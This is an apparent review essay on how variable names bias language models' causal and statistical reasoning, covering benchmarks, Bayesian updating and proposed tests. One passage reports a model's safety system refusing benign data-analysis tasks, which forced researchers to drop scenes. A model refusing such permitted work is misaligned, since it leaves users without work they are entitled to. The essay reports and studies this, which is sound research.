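Kasetty and colleagues compared three kinds of variable name. Some were random letters, some came from a familiar pair in the Tübingen collection, and some came from the same collection but did not belong together, as in "age causes temperature". With two variables and an intervention on the effect, the models scored as follows, on 15 sets of names of each kind:

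| Model | Random letters | Familiar pair | Mismatched names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

A difference of 0.07 here corresponds to a single set of names. The scores on familiar pairs are far above zero, so Kasetty and colleagues are right that the GPT models do not rely purely on memorised relationships. They also tested Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), but both did too poorly with every kind of name for us to learn much from the results.

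GPT-4o may still rely partly on the variable names, since it scored 0.73 with mismatched names and 1.00 with random letters. The mismatched names contradict common knowledge only before the intervention, when the model has to accept the statement that age causes temperature. After the intervention, the correct answer is that age does not affect temperature, which agrees with common knowledge. The model would lose the point if it rejected the earlier statement, so this is the likeliest source of the lower scores, although the published figures don't separate the two answers.

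GPT-4 Turbo also had trouble with one of the three-variable systems. In this system, an unrelated variable such as age causes both altitude and temperature, and the list omits the familiar effect of altitude on temperature. When the intervention was on age, the model's accuracy across all the relationships was 0.96 with random letters and 0.62 with the familiar pair. The drop could mean that the model sometimes assumed the missing effect, but the scores do not show which questions it got wrong.

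These prompts were much easier to follow than Yamin and colleagues' stories. They stated each relationship in the form "altitude causes temperature", named the intervention, and used at most three variables. GPT-4o handled most of these contradictions but failed on many that were spread across a story. A tester who uses only short, explicit contradictions may therefore underestimate how much the names affect a model's answers in ordinary text.

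### Policy findings that defy intuition

The same familiar names can suggest different things to different models. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collected 40 policies whose effects researchers had estimated with credible methods, and classified each finding by whether an informed layperson would expect it. One counter-intuitive finding was that fining parents who collected their children late from day care made lateness more common. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 answered questions about every policy ten times with each of five kinds of prompt, giving 8,000 answers in total.

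The prompts supplied no data, so a model had to remember the finding or work out the likely effect. The study therefore does not test for causal mimicry. The conflict is between the result of a particular study and the general expectation that fines discourage whatever they punish, both of which a model may have learned.

Fourteen of the cases were yes-or-no questions, and the models got 98.7% of them right. The correct answer to all fourteen was no, so a model that always said no would have scored 100%. The other 26 cases are more informative. They asked whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. Accuracy on the eight counter-intuitive cases among them ranged widely:

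| Model | All 26 cases | Eight counter-intuitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% |

He concludes that intuitiveness matters more than the choice of model or prompt, but the averages do not support this. Across all models and prompts, accuracy was 69% on the counter-intuitive cases and 68.2% on the obvious ones. He bases the conclusion on a statistical analysis in which differences between cases account for 67% of the unexplained variation. But that analysis has a separate term for intuitiveness, so the 67% measures how much the cases differ for other reasons.

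A gap does appear when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, which raised accuracy over a plain question by 26.7 points on the obvious cases but by only 13.8 points on the counter-intuitive ones. Accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases reached 83.8%, compared with about 97% (calculated from He's published averages) on the other 18 cases. With only eight counter-intuitive cases, one or two difficult ones could produce a gap of this size. The day-care fines and a case about laws on carrying concealed handguns had overall accuracies of 39% and 38%, while the remaining six averaged about 79%, which is higher than the obvious cases. Researchers also still debate the effect of the handgun laws, as He acknowledges.

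The wording of the question may explain more of the errors than intuition does. The fines increased lateness, so lateness would have decreased without them, and the correct answer is "decrease". A model that recalls the study correctly but doesn't reverse the effect will answer "increase". When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the errors were "decrease", which He attributes to misleading intuition, but the same mistake would produce this pattern. With the plain question, the models also got only about 73% of the 18 other cases right, even though intuition leads to the correct answer in most of them. Step-by-step reasoning would help a model keep track of the reversal, which could explain much of the improvement.

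He found no relation between how often a study had been cited and how accurately the models answered, and argues that models that only recited facts would have done better on famous studies. This is weak evidence because there were only 40 cases, and having memorized a famous finding doesn't help a model that misinterprets the question. Asking each model directly what the day-care study found would have shown whether it could recall the result.

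Models differ in what they infer from the same names, so a tester's own sense of what is surprising is not a safe guide for designing a contradiction test. For example, a table in which fines reduce lateness agrees with most people's intuition but contradicts the published finding, which GPT-5.2 may well have memorized. It is better to record the model's names-only baseline first and then build data that oppose it, much as Yamin and colleagues asked the model about each relation before showing it the story.

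## Measuring how much contrary data changes the answer

An all-or-nothing contradiction test counts the familiar answer as a failure. But a model that still answers "raises" after seeing one contrary table may be correctly weighing that table against well-supported prior knowledge.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, shows how far this objection holds. In terms of odds, it is

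$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{smoking raises mortality})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{smoking lowers mortality})}$$

Suppose a reader is 99% sure that smoking raises mortality (odds of 99 to 1) and then sees data that favour the opposite by 20 to 1. The odds fall to 99/20, or 4.95 to 1, which is a probability of 83%, so the right answer is still "raises". A second independent dataset of equal strength cuts the odds to about 0.25 to 1, or 20%, and the answer should change. If the variables have placeholder names instead, the reader has no reason to favour either direction and starts from 50%, so the first dataset alone lowers the probability of "raises" to about 5%.

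So the same table can justify "raises" under the heading "smoked" and "lowers" under the heading X2. We would expect even a perfect reasoner to show a name gap here, so a single contradicting table cannot distinguish such a reasoner from a model that ignores data. A tester has to supply different amounts of contrary data and measure how much the answer changes. The first reader, who saw "smoked", went from 99% to 83% confidence in "raises", and the second, who saw X2, went from 50% to 5%, but the data divided the odds by 20 in both cases.

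This defence only works for questions about the world, because the 99% is a belief about real people. If a program generated the table, the programmer chose the effect, and medical research doesn't determine that choice. It may be reasonable to guess that most simulated tables imitate reality, so the prompt should rule this out for the table in question, for example by stating that a coin toss decided whether smoking raises or lowers mortality. The starting point is then 50% whatever the columns are called, and a model that starts from 99% is answering a question about real people instead.

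With real records, a larger sample makes it harder to defend keeping the original answer despite contrary data, provided the reader accepts the stated assumptions. A reader who doubts that age is the only confounder can keep the original answer however large the table is, because more rows do not remove confounding.

### Names and examples on twenty datasets

The most detailed measurements of this kind come from *Variable names provide priors* (November 2026). Ma, Chen and colleagues gave five models up to 100 rows of a table as examples and asked them to predict one number in a new row. Three were proprietary (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) and two were open-weight (DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B). None used extended reasoning or tools. The 20 datasets came from nine fields, including structural engineering, dentistry and bicycle hire,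 and six of them appeared after the models' training data ended.

Ma and colleagues scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones. These are medians over the models and datasets:

| Examples in the prompt | R² with names | R² without names | Gain from names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.335 | −13.4 | 13.1 |
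| 5 | 0.346 | 0.003 | 0.343 |
| 100 | 0.865 | 0.825 | 0.04 |

The names helped a lot when the model had five examples and very little when it had 100. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, since fixed prior knowledge matters less as data accumulate. But the pattern is weak evidence for Bayes' rule in particular, because a score of 0.825 leaves little room for names to improve it. *CausalGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that combines a model's prior with data to estimate causal effects. With 672 records, hiding the names made almost no difference.

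With five examples, Ma and colleagues also shuffled the names of the input columns, so that each described the wrong values. This reduced the gain over no names from 0.343 to 0.046, and most of what remained came from the name of the quantity to be predicted, which they had left correct. Names from an unrelated field, such as bicycle-hire terms on dental data, gave a change of −0.063. So meaningful names help only when they match their values.

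The wrong names did surprisingly little harm. A model that relied on the shuffled headings should have done clearly worse than one given no headings. Perhaps the models gave the names less weight because the values didn't fit them, or the errors the names caused were small compared with those that anyone would make with only five examples. Adding an instruction to think about causal relationships also had almost no effect, changing the median score by less than 0.001 with five examples.

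### Examples that fit two formulas

In real datasets, the names and the numbers usually point the same way. To separate their effects, Ma and colleagues wrote 25 tasks based on textbook formulas in which two inputs play different roles. One concerns a loaded beam, whose sag depends on the width and depth of its cross-section:

$$\text{sag} = \frac{C}{\text{width} \times \text{depth}^3}$$

C is a constant not given in the prompt. Width and depth are equal in each of the five examples. If C is 200 million and both dimensions are 100 mm, the sag is 2 mm, and swapping the two columns would not change it. The examples therefore cannot show which input is cubed.

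The model then has to predict the sag for unequal dimensions. The real formula gives 0.25 mm for a beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep, and 1 mm for one 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep. Swapping the names of the two dimensions swaps these answers. Ma and colleagues ran each task with the original names, with the names swapped, and with neutral descriptions such as "first geometric dimension".

To measure which formula a model followed, they compared its predictions for a pair of inputs, u and v, and for the same pair exchanged. With ŷ for the prediction and f for the real formula, the relation score is

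$$T = \frac{\log \hat{y}(u,v) - \log \hat{y}(v,u)}{\log f(u,v) - \log f(v,u)}$$

A difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so the score doesn't change if both predictions are too large or too small by the same factor. It measures only how the model assigns the roles. A model that predicts 0.25 and 1 gets a score of 1 because its ratio matches the real one. A model that predicts 1 and 0.25 has the roles reversed and gets −1. Predicting the same sag for both beams gives 0, and predicting 0.5 and 1 gives 0.5.

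The models' answers depended on the variable names. The median score was positive in all 25 tasks with the original names, negative in all 25 with the swapped names, and between 0.00 and 0.02 with neutral descriptions. As in the example of rain and wet pavement, this is not a mistake, because only the names distinguish the two roles.

### Contradicting examples and the prior weight

For 12 of the tasks, Ma and colleagues then replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the variable names. Each contradicting example had unequal inputs and an output calculated from the formula with the inputs' roles reversed. For instance, a beam 120 mm wide and 180 mm deep should sag 0.29 mm, but a contradicting example would give 0.64 mm.

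With neutral descriptions, the median relation score fell from 0 to −0.86 as the number of contradicting examples rose from none to five, so the models could infer the reversed roles from the examples when the variables had no familiar names. With the original names, the score started at 0.89 and fell only to −0.24. About 2.4 contradicting examples with neutral descriptions produced the same score as five with the original names.

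The prior weight expresses this resistance as a share:

$$\text{prior weight} = \frac{T_{\text{names}} - T_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - T_{\text{neutral}}}$$

The denominator is the distance from the score without names to a score of 1, which is full agreement with the names. The numerator is how much of that distance the names cover. With five contradicting examples, the median scores give

$$\frac{-0.24 - (-0.86)}{1 - (-0.86)} = \frac{0.62}{1.86} \approx 0.33$$

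Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, the prior weight for all the models together was 0.43. It varied widely between models. The last two columns of the next table come from a larger experiment with 20 examples per prompt. They give the probability that a model's predictions implied for the familiar roles at the start, and the factor by which each contradicting example raised the odds of the reversed roles:

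| Model | Prior weight | Starting probability | Factor per contradicting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 92% | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 90% | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 81% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 72% | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 60% | 1.07 |

A model with a low prior weight can still be a poor analyst. DeepSeek-V3.2 made little use of either the names or the examples. After four contradicting examples with neutral descriptions, its relation score was −0.30, while those of Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 were all below −0.80. When the examples did not determine the roles, the models with high prior weights predicted best. With 20 such examples, the typical error was 17% for Gemini 3 Flash and 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

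The prior weight depended on the task as much as on the model. It was 0.17 for a formula about bending and twisting a shaft and 1.00 for one about the strength of soil. In the soil task, five contradicting examples produced a median score of −0.97 with neutral descriptions and +1.00 with names, although the numbers in the prompts were the same. With names, the models followed a textbook formula that the data plainly contradicted, which is as close to mimicry as a prediction task can come.

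### What the Bayesian fit establishes

Ma and colleagues asked whether the predictions shifted in the way that Bayes' rule requires. They modelled an observer who considers only two possibilities, that the roles are as the names imply or that they are reversed. After k contradicting examples, the observer's probability for the familiar roles is

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - kb)}}$$

where a is the logarithm of the starting odds and b the logarithm of the factor per example. The predicted relation score is

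$$T_k = 2\pi_k - 1$$

With neutral descriptions, a is 0. The same b applies with and without names, so the names can change only the starting point.

For example, at Gemini's median values, the starting probability is 92%, or odds of 11.5 to 1. Each contradicting example divides the odds by 1.52, so five of them reduce the odds to about 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of 59% and a relation score of 0.17. After 20 such examples, the score is −0.99.

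This observer described four of the five models fairly well. Ma and colleagues fitted it to prompts with at most five contradicting examples, then used it to predict the prior weights for 8, 12, 16 and 20 examples. The correlations between predicted and observed weights were 0.87 to 0.997 for every model except DeepSeek-V3.2, where the correlation was −0.80. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each rests on four points and almost any two falling curves correlate. The predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. The typical error in the relation score, on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from 0.26 for GPT-5.2 to 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5. On the soil task, Claude followed the variable names even when all 20 examples contradicted them.

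A more serious problem with using the result to defend the models is that the factor per example is chosen only to fit the predictions best, so it need not be reasonable. The fitted values are 1.07 to 1.58. But the examples come straight from a formula, and someone who knows how beams behave could work out C from the examples with equal inputs. A single beam that sags 0.64 mm instead of 0.29 mm would then be almost conclusive, and should change the odds by a factor of hundreds or more.

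The row to be predicted has the same column headings as the examples, so the prediction should follow the examples even if somebody switched the headings, as an engineer might suspect because real beams do not behave like this. The models' behaviour roughly resembles Bayesian updating, but they update far too slowly for the evidence. That description is more accurate than "ignores the data", but it doesn't justify the answers.

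The experiment also does not establish how the model reaches its answers, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A curve that fits Bayes' rule does not show that the model represents two hypotheses and multiplies odds. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) likewise accepts that trained networks can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks but denies that this makes the training itself Bayesian.

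Other work has found that models can also give up a well-founded belief too easily. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studied what happens when a calculator or a user proposes an answer to a sum. The paper uses "prior weight" in a different sense, for an exponent on the model's initial odds. Bayes' rule sets this exponent at 1, but the measured values ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. With an exponent of 0.4, initial odds of 99 to 1 shrink to about 6.3 to 1. Data favouring the opposite by 20 to 1 then reduce the model's confidence to 24%, whereas Bayes' rule would leave it at 83%. The study tested suggested answers rather than datasets, so its evidence on this point is indirect.

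Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found that models overreact to real experimental results. They gave models hypotheses, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity, and asked for a probability before showing any evidence and again after each new result. Every model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its odds more on average than the outcomes justified. Some of this may be noise, since random variation in the stated probabilities would also make them move too much. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models inferred more from new data than a rational agent would.

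These findings are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues if resistance depends on how familiar the claim is. A textbook formula for soil strength and the claim that smoking kills both appear in many documents, while very few discuss a particular combination of drug, gene and cancer cell line.

### A graded test for causal questions

The beam and soil tasks involve prediction, and a good prediction doesn't have to rely on a causal effect. The tasks also have only two inputs, simple formulas, and no confounders. But the same procedure can be used for causal questions by replacing the contradicting examples with contradicting tables of different sizes.

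Dividing every count in the invented smoking table by ten gives 100 people: 2 of 40 younger smokers died, 2 of 20 younger non-smokers, 4 of 10 older smokers, and 15 of 30 older non-smokers. The prompt states that age is the only confounder and that one of two sets of death rates produced the records. Either the true rates are those in the table, and smoking lowers mortality by 7 percentage points, or the rates for smokers and non-smokers are swapped within each age group, and smoking raises it by 7.

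The strength of the evidence is then a matter of multiplication. For younger smokers, the death rate is 5% on the first possibility and 10% on the second. With 2 deaths and 38 survivors, the data favour the first by

$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.10}\right)^{2} \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{38} \approx 1.95$$

The other three groups contribute factors of 1.51, 1.22 and 1.84, and the product of all four is about 6.65. A table of 200 people with the same proportions squares this figure, and one of 300 cubes it. A perfect Bayesian would give these probabilities that smoking raises mortality:

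| People in the table | Evidence for "lowers" | Starting from 99% | Starting from 50% | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 99% | 50% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 6.65 to 1 | 94% | 13% | 0.93 |
| 200 | 44 to 1 | 69% | 2% | 0.68 |
| 300 | 294 to 1 | 25% | 0.3% | 0.25 |
| 400 | 1,960 to 1 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.05 |

The prior weight here uses the same formula as before, with each probability P converted to a score of 2P − 1. A perfect reasoner who starts from 99% has a prior weight of 0.93 after seeing data from 100 people and 0.05 after seeing data from 400. We therefore can't treat a high prior weight as a sign of mimicry without knowing how strong the evidence was.

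For each table size, the tester asks each model for a probability from 0 to 100, once with familiar names and once with placeholders, using a new conversation each time. Plotting the answers against table size gives two curves. If both are flat, the model is not using the data under either set of names. If only the placeholder curve falls, the model can read the table but answers from the familiar names instead, which is mimicry. A Bayesian answering a question about the world would produce two falling curves, with the curve for familiar names falling at larger table sizes.

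When the prompt says that a coin toss decided the direction, the two curves should coincide, and any gap between them is mimicry. A second prompt can present the same table as data about real people, where some gap is legitimate. Comparing the answers to the two prompts shows whether the model separates general information about smoking from the information given about this table.

A tester can also state the starting belief in the prompt instead of relying on the variable names to suggest it. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) does this by keeping a patient's evidence fixed while varying the earlier risk estimate between 10% and 90%. In the smoking test, the tester could state in the prompt that the program makes X2 harmful in 99% of its runs. The correct answers are then those in the "Starting from 99%" column, with no familiar name involved.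 A model that gets these right but barely changes its answer when the variable is named "smoked" can apply Bayes' rule.

Varying the size of the effect is a further check. The evidence per person grows roughly with the square of the difference between the two sets of rates, so an effect half as large needs about four times as many people to give the same odds. A model that weighs evidence properly should answer similarly in both cases. People often don't, because their confidence depends more on the size of an effect than on the amount of data behind it, a psychological finding that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention in *Same Answer, Different Future*.

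Two possibilities are too few for real data, because an analyst would also consider no effect and effects of other sizes. *Causal Support* (2021) models a causal judgement from counts as a Bayesian update over any finite set of possible explanations. This model has predicted human judgements better than simpler rules, such as taking the difference between two proportions.

### Keeping the two curves comparable

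Using placeholder names does not guarantee that a model starts without assuming a causal link. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models lists of 20 to 100 patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ratings were no lower for invented treatments or "Medicine Y" than for real drugs.

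Carro and colleagues take this as support for the view that models merely reproduce causal language. But memorised claims about particular drugs can't explain high ratings for a drug that doesn't exist. The scale may partly explain them, because it has no values for a harmful treatment, so any uncertainty pushes the average above zero. Asking for the probability that a treatment raises the outcome avoids that problem. Including mirror-image tables in which the treatment is harmful also helps, since a general bias towards "raises" would then appear under both sets of names. Ma and colleagues ran such a check with neutral descriptions, and the median score moved almost equally far in both directions, to 0.86 and −0.86.

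Stated probabilities are too coarse to measure belief near 0% or 100%. In Igoe and colleagues' study, models that wrote their probabilities as text used fewer than 100 different values. If a model rounds 99.7% to 100%, its stated odds become infinite, and no table could shift them. The curves are therefore more informative in the middle, where the answer crosses 50%, than at the ends.

The form of the data can matter as much as the amount. Li and colleagues showed models 64 coin tosses, either as a list or as a count of heads and tails, then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence counted for, which should be 64 in both forms. Across nine open-weight models that answered directly, the result ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the count, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than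 the smallest. A tester who gave small tables as rows and large ones as counts would produce a bend in the curve unrelated to the variable names.

Most of this error disappeared when the models could work through the problem first. Three of the open-weight models added the new counts to the old ones in writing and answered from the total. They then treated the 64 tosses as equivalent to 58 to 67, whether the tosses were given as a list or a count. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also treated both forms as equivalent to about 64 tosses, but GPT-6 Sol gave the count only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. A graded causal test should therefore use one format throughout and let the model write out its counts before it answers. The models in Ma and colleagues' contradiction tasks had to reply with a single number, so the prior weights measured there may overstate how much the same models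 would rely on the variable names if they could calculate first.

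## Testing models that analyse data with code

A model that can write and run code doesn't have to do arithmetic without tools or judge independence by reading printed numbers. If it gets the invented smoking table as a file, it can calculate the −7 points whatever the columns are called. But the names can still affect which columns it adjusts for, which method it uses and what it says the number means.

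Variable names should often influence a model's analysis. For example, a model estimating the effect of smoking is right to leave out a column called "blood pressure at follow-up", because the name indicates that blood pressure was measured after the smoking.

Mimicry begins when the model lets a variable's name override a result. In the plainest case, its script prints −7, but it writes in its summary that smoking raised mortality. Mimicry is harder to see when the model finds −7 implausible, decides that somebody coded "died" backwards, swaps the zeros and ones, and reports +7. The summary then matches the output, but the model took the sign from the name. A human analyst might also suspect a coding error, but would look for evidence of one and tell the reader about the change.

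### Answers with and without code

CausalPitfalls, the benchmark that Du and colleagues published with their drink-label test, compares the answers ten models gave directly from the data with those they gave after running code. It has 15 challenges in six categories, covering traps such as Simpson's paradox and applying a result to the wrong population. Each challenge has five simulated datasets of more than 500 rows and a question asked in the five versions with fewer and fewer hints.

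GPT-4o marked the answers against a rubric. On Simpson's paradox, for example, full marks required recognising the confounder, describing the relationship within subgroups, and stating that the overall figure misleads. Scores are percentages of the available marks. The averages below come from the published scores of all ten models, and OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest overall score:

| Category | Ten models, direct | Ten models, code | o4-mini, direct | o4-mini, code |
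|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding and selection | 20.7 | 28.8 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| Interventions | 38.0 | 33.5 | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| Counterfactuals | 10.6 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 17.0 |
| Effects through an intermediate variable | 37.8 | 33.4 | 57.7 | 50.0 |
| Causal discovery | 15.2 | 15.7 | 37.0 | 26.7 |
| Applying results elsewhere | 16.7 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 50.7 |
| Overall | 23.2 | 25.2 | 40.7 | 43.0 |

In Du and colleagues' tests, using code clearly raised the average score in only two categories and lowered it in three, while the gap between the best and worst models grew from 27 to 35 points. These results don't support the paper's claims that code brings substantial gains on every task and brings the models closer together. GPT-4.1 gained 12 points overall, but Mistral-7B lost almost half its score. Crashed scripts explain part of such losses, since one chance to debug could bring the weak models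 back to about the scores they got without code. Code helped o4-mini most when the question gave no hints, raising its score from 17.8 to 32.8.

Three doctoral students in statistics checked 150 of GPT-4o's marks, and theirs differed by an average of 11% of the marks available. This is larger than most of the differences in the table, although errors in both directions would partly cancel out. The rubric also gives marks for mentioning the confounder, which a model may do because it has memorised the standard lesson about Simpson's paradox. So the benchmark measures how well models avoid statistical traps, but gives little indication of whether running code makes them rely less on names. The published drink-label answers don't distinguish between the two ways of answering either.

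### Choosing a method and computing an effect

A wrong estimate can come from a bad plan or from bad execution. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores the two separately on 174 questions about 139 real datasets, taken from 73 published papers and three textbooks. For each question, the model must name a strategy, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables (the columns to adjust for) and any other details the strategy needs. It must then give an estimate with a standard error. A leading language model named the right general strategy in 81% of cases but got the entire plan right in 38%. Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the details of research design are a bigger obstacle than computation.

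In *CauSciBench*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues tested models on more than 300 questions from research papers, textbooks and simulations. On the questions from research papers, OpenAI's o3 identified the outcome correctly 95% of the time and the treatment 83% of the time, but its accuracy on control variables was only 52%. The other OpenAI models with published figures scored between 49% and 55% on controls. Models, especially smaller ones, also tended to default to ordinary regression.

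Analysts depend most on what the columns mean when they choose controls, so we expect names to have the most influence there. But a low score on controls doesn't show that a model followed a familiar claim. It may not even show a mistake, because different sets of controls can remove the same confounding, and a researcher's published choice is one valid answer among several. For example, if age influences smoking only through income, and income influences death only through smoking, then adjusting for either age or income is enough.

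A model may also be able to recall the results of published studies. One of Acharya and colleagues' sample questions asks how education affects earnings, using data from a well-known 1993 study by the economist David Card, and the expected answer is Card's own estimate. But recall does not seem to have helped much overall. When asked directly, GPT-5-mini scored 61 out of 100 for its choice of method on the research papers, compared with 85 on the textbook questions and 89 on the simulated ones, which it could not have memorised. The lower score on research papers is more likely due to real studies having more columns, messier data and more complicated designs.

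### Stories generated from a hidden causal model

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generate every question in *CausalDS* to avoid published answers. They released the benchmark in July 2026 and revised it in October. A program first picks a small causal pattern, such as a chain or a fork, and sometimes joins one or two more to it at a shared variable to form the causal graph. A language model then names the variables, usually starting from a real cause-and-effect pair in CauseNet, the collection of web claims that Yamin and colleagues also used. An automated check rejects names that suggest an arrow the graph lacks. The language model then writes a story that describes the arrows, and another check sends the story back if it omits or reverses an arrow.

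The program also turns the graph into a structural causal model and simulates a table from it. In the harder versions, it replaces some variables with several noisy measurements and gives their true values in only 4% to 15% of the rows. The model under test receives the story, the table and a question, and works in an environment without internet access. The story states the causal structure, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the column headings.

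Sometimes the right answer is to abstain, because the effect is not identifiable. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. The permeability of the subsoil, which nobody recorded, influences both whether they irrigate and how much soil erodes. The question concerns the average effect of irrigation on erosion across all farms. Adjustment is impossible without the permeability figures. The subsidy is what statisticians call an instrument, since it influences erosion only by changing who irrigates. If it never discourages anyone from irrigating, it reveals the effect on the farms whose decision it changes. Suppose those are 40% of farms, and irrigation costs each of them 2 extra tons of soil per hectare. Then

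$$\text{ATE} = 0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times (\text{effect on the other farms})$$

and the data do not determine the last term. At least seven of the twelve models claimed in all three runs that the average effect was identifiable anyway. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, worked out the problem with the instrument but then guessed that the question "likely comes from a course or dataset" that expects the other answer. This is close to mimicry, although what the model repeated was a supposed textbook answer and not a causal claim.

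### The latest scores

Leban and colleagues set two exams. The 100 tasks of the realistic exam roughly follow the mix found in existing causal studies and benchmarks, and the 200 tasks of the hard exam have noisier measurements and more difficult graphs. Each model took both exams three times. The table gives average results for tasks marked simply right or wrong, such as yes-or-no questions. The abstention columns cover only the tasks where the model should have abstained or did abstain:

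| Model | Realistic, right-or-wrong tasks | Realistic, abstention | Hard, right-or-wrong tasks | Hard, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 95.8% | 90.4% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 60.4% | 65.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 72.5% | 69.0% | 72.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.8% | 54.6% | 78.5% | 74.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 45.8% | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 52.1% | 85.4% | 84.1% |
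| Qwen 3.6 35B | 66.5% | 41.2% | 57.6% | 46.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.1% is based on 34 tasks, with a 95% interval from 83.6% to 99.2%. Its advantage on the realistic exam comes mostly from declining to answer when it should. Claude Opus 4.8 got every task graded right or wrong correct when the quantity was identifiable, but often gave an answer when it was not.

Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam understates its ability, because the provider's safety system refused some tasks and each refusal counted as a failure. Before assembling the hard exam, Leban and colleagues showed Fable 686 candidate scenes and removed the 67 that triggered a refusal. Fable had the second-best score on that exam's right-or-wrong tasks. Its score rose from 68.6% to 85.4%, but the exams differ in too many other ways for the rise to show how much the refusals lowered the first score.

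The ranking changes when numerical answers also count. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, leads the hard exam on the combined score, and Astra comes fourth because its confidence intervals are often too narrow. Across both exams, 52% of failures were numerical or statistical, 43% were errors of causal reasoning, and the rest came from tool failures.

Choosing controls was almost never the problem here, although it was the weak point on real studies. Leban and colleagues count only 14 wrong adjustment sets in 10,800 graded answers, though few of the tasks asked for such a set directly. When a task asked for the causal graph behind the story, the models recovered it exactly in 606 of 612 attempts. Current models can apparently work out what to adjust for once someone tells them the causal structure. The difficulty with real data may be inferring that structure from column names and a short description,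 although the real-data studies also used older models.

A model's script is a less reliable guide to whether its answer is right than one might hope. Leban and colleagues examined the last substantial script in 1,598 attempts at numerical tasks by eight leading models. One group of tasks used "front-door" graphs, in which an unrecorded variable confounds the treatment and the outcome, but the effect can still be identified because all of it passes through a recorded intermediate variable. On these tasks, the script used a front-door formula in 67% of the failed attempts and 55% of the successful ones. In most failures on numerical tasks, the estimate was reasonable but the interval was too narrow to include the true value.

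### The same numbers under four stories

An appendix to *CausalDS* reports a test that changes only the story and the names. Leban and colleagues built ten sets of four scenes. Within a set, the graph, the numbers and the correct answer are identical, but each scene has its own story and variable names. Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B attempted each of the 40 tasks once. Every answer received an error score from 0 (perfect) to 1, and the measure of interest is the difference between the highest and lowest scores within a set:

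| Model | Sets with a difference above 0.001 | Sets with a difference above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

On the numerical tasks with stable results, Kimi's estimates agreed to at least ten digits across all four stories. This is strong evidence that, once a model has chosen a plan, the estimate depends on the data and not the names.

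The largest differences came from decisions about whether to answer at all. In one set of four stories, the task was to estimate an effect in a front-door graph. Kimi wrongly abstained on two and gave identical estimates on the other two. Qwen abstained on the same two, answered one of the others, and ran out of context on the last. Leban and colleagues argue that this agreement rules out chance, but two models that each picked two of the four stories at random would pick the same pair one time in six. Kimi's answers also vary when the story stays the same. On the realistic exam, it passed 91.2% of a fixed set of right-or-wrong tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 61.8% in all three. Repeating each story several times would have shown whether the wording was responsible.

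In another set of four stories, the effect was not identifiable, and Qwen recognised this in three of them. The fourth was about rainfall, which researchers could measure only indirectly, with gauges and satellites. Qwen claimed that these two measurements made the effect identifiable. The story had suggested a real statistical method that uses two proxies of an unrecorded confounder, and Qwen's argument resembles it, but the method needs further assumptions, which Qwen neither stated nor checked.

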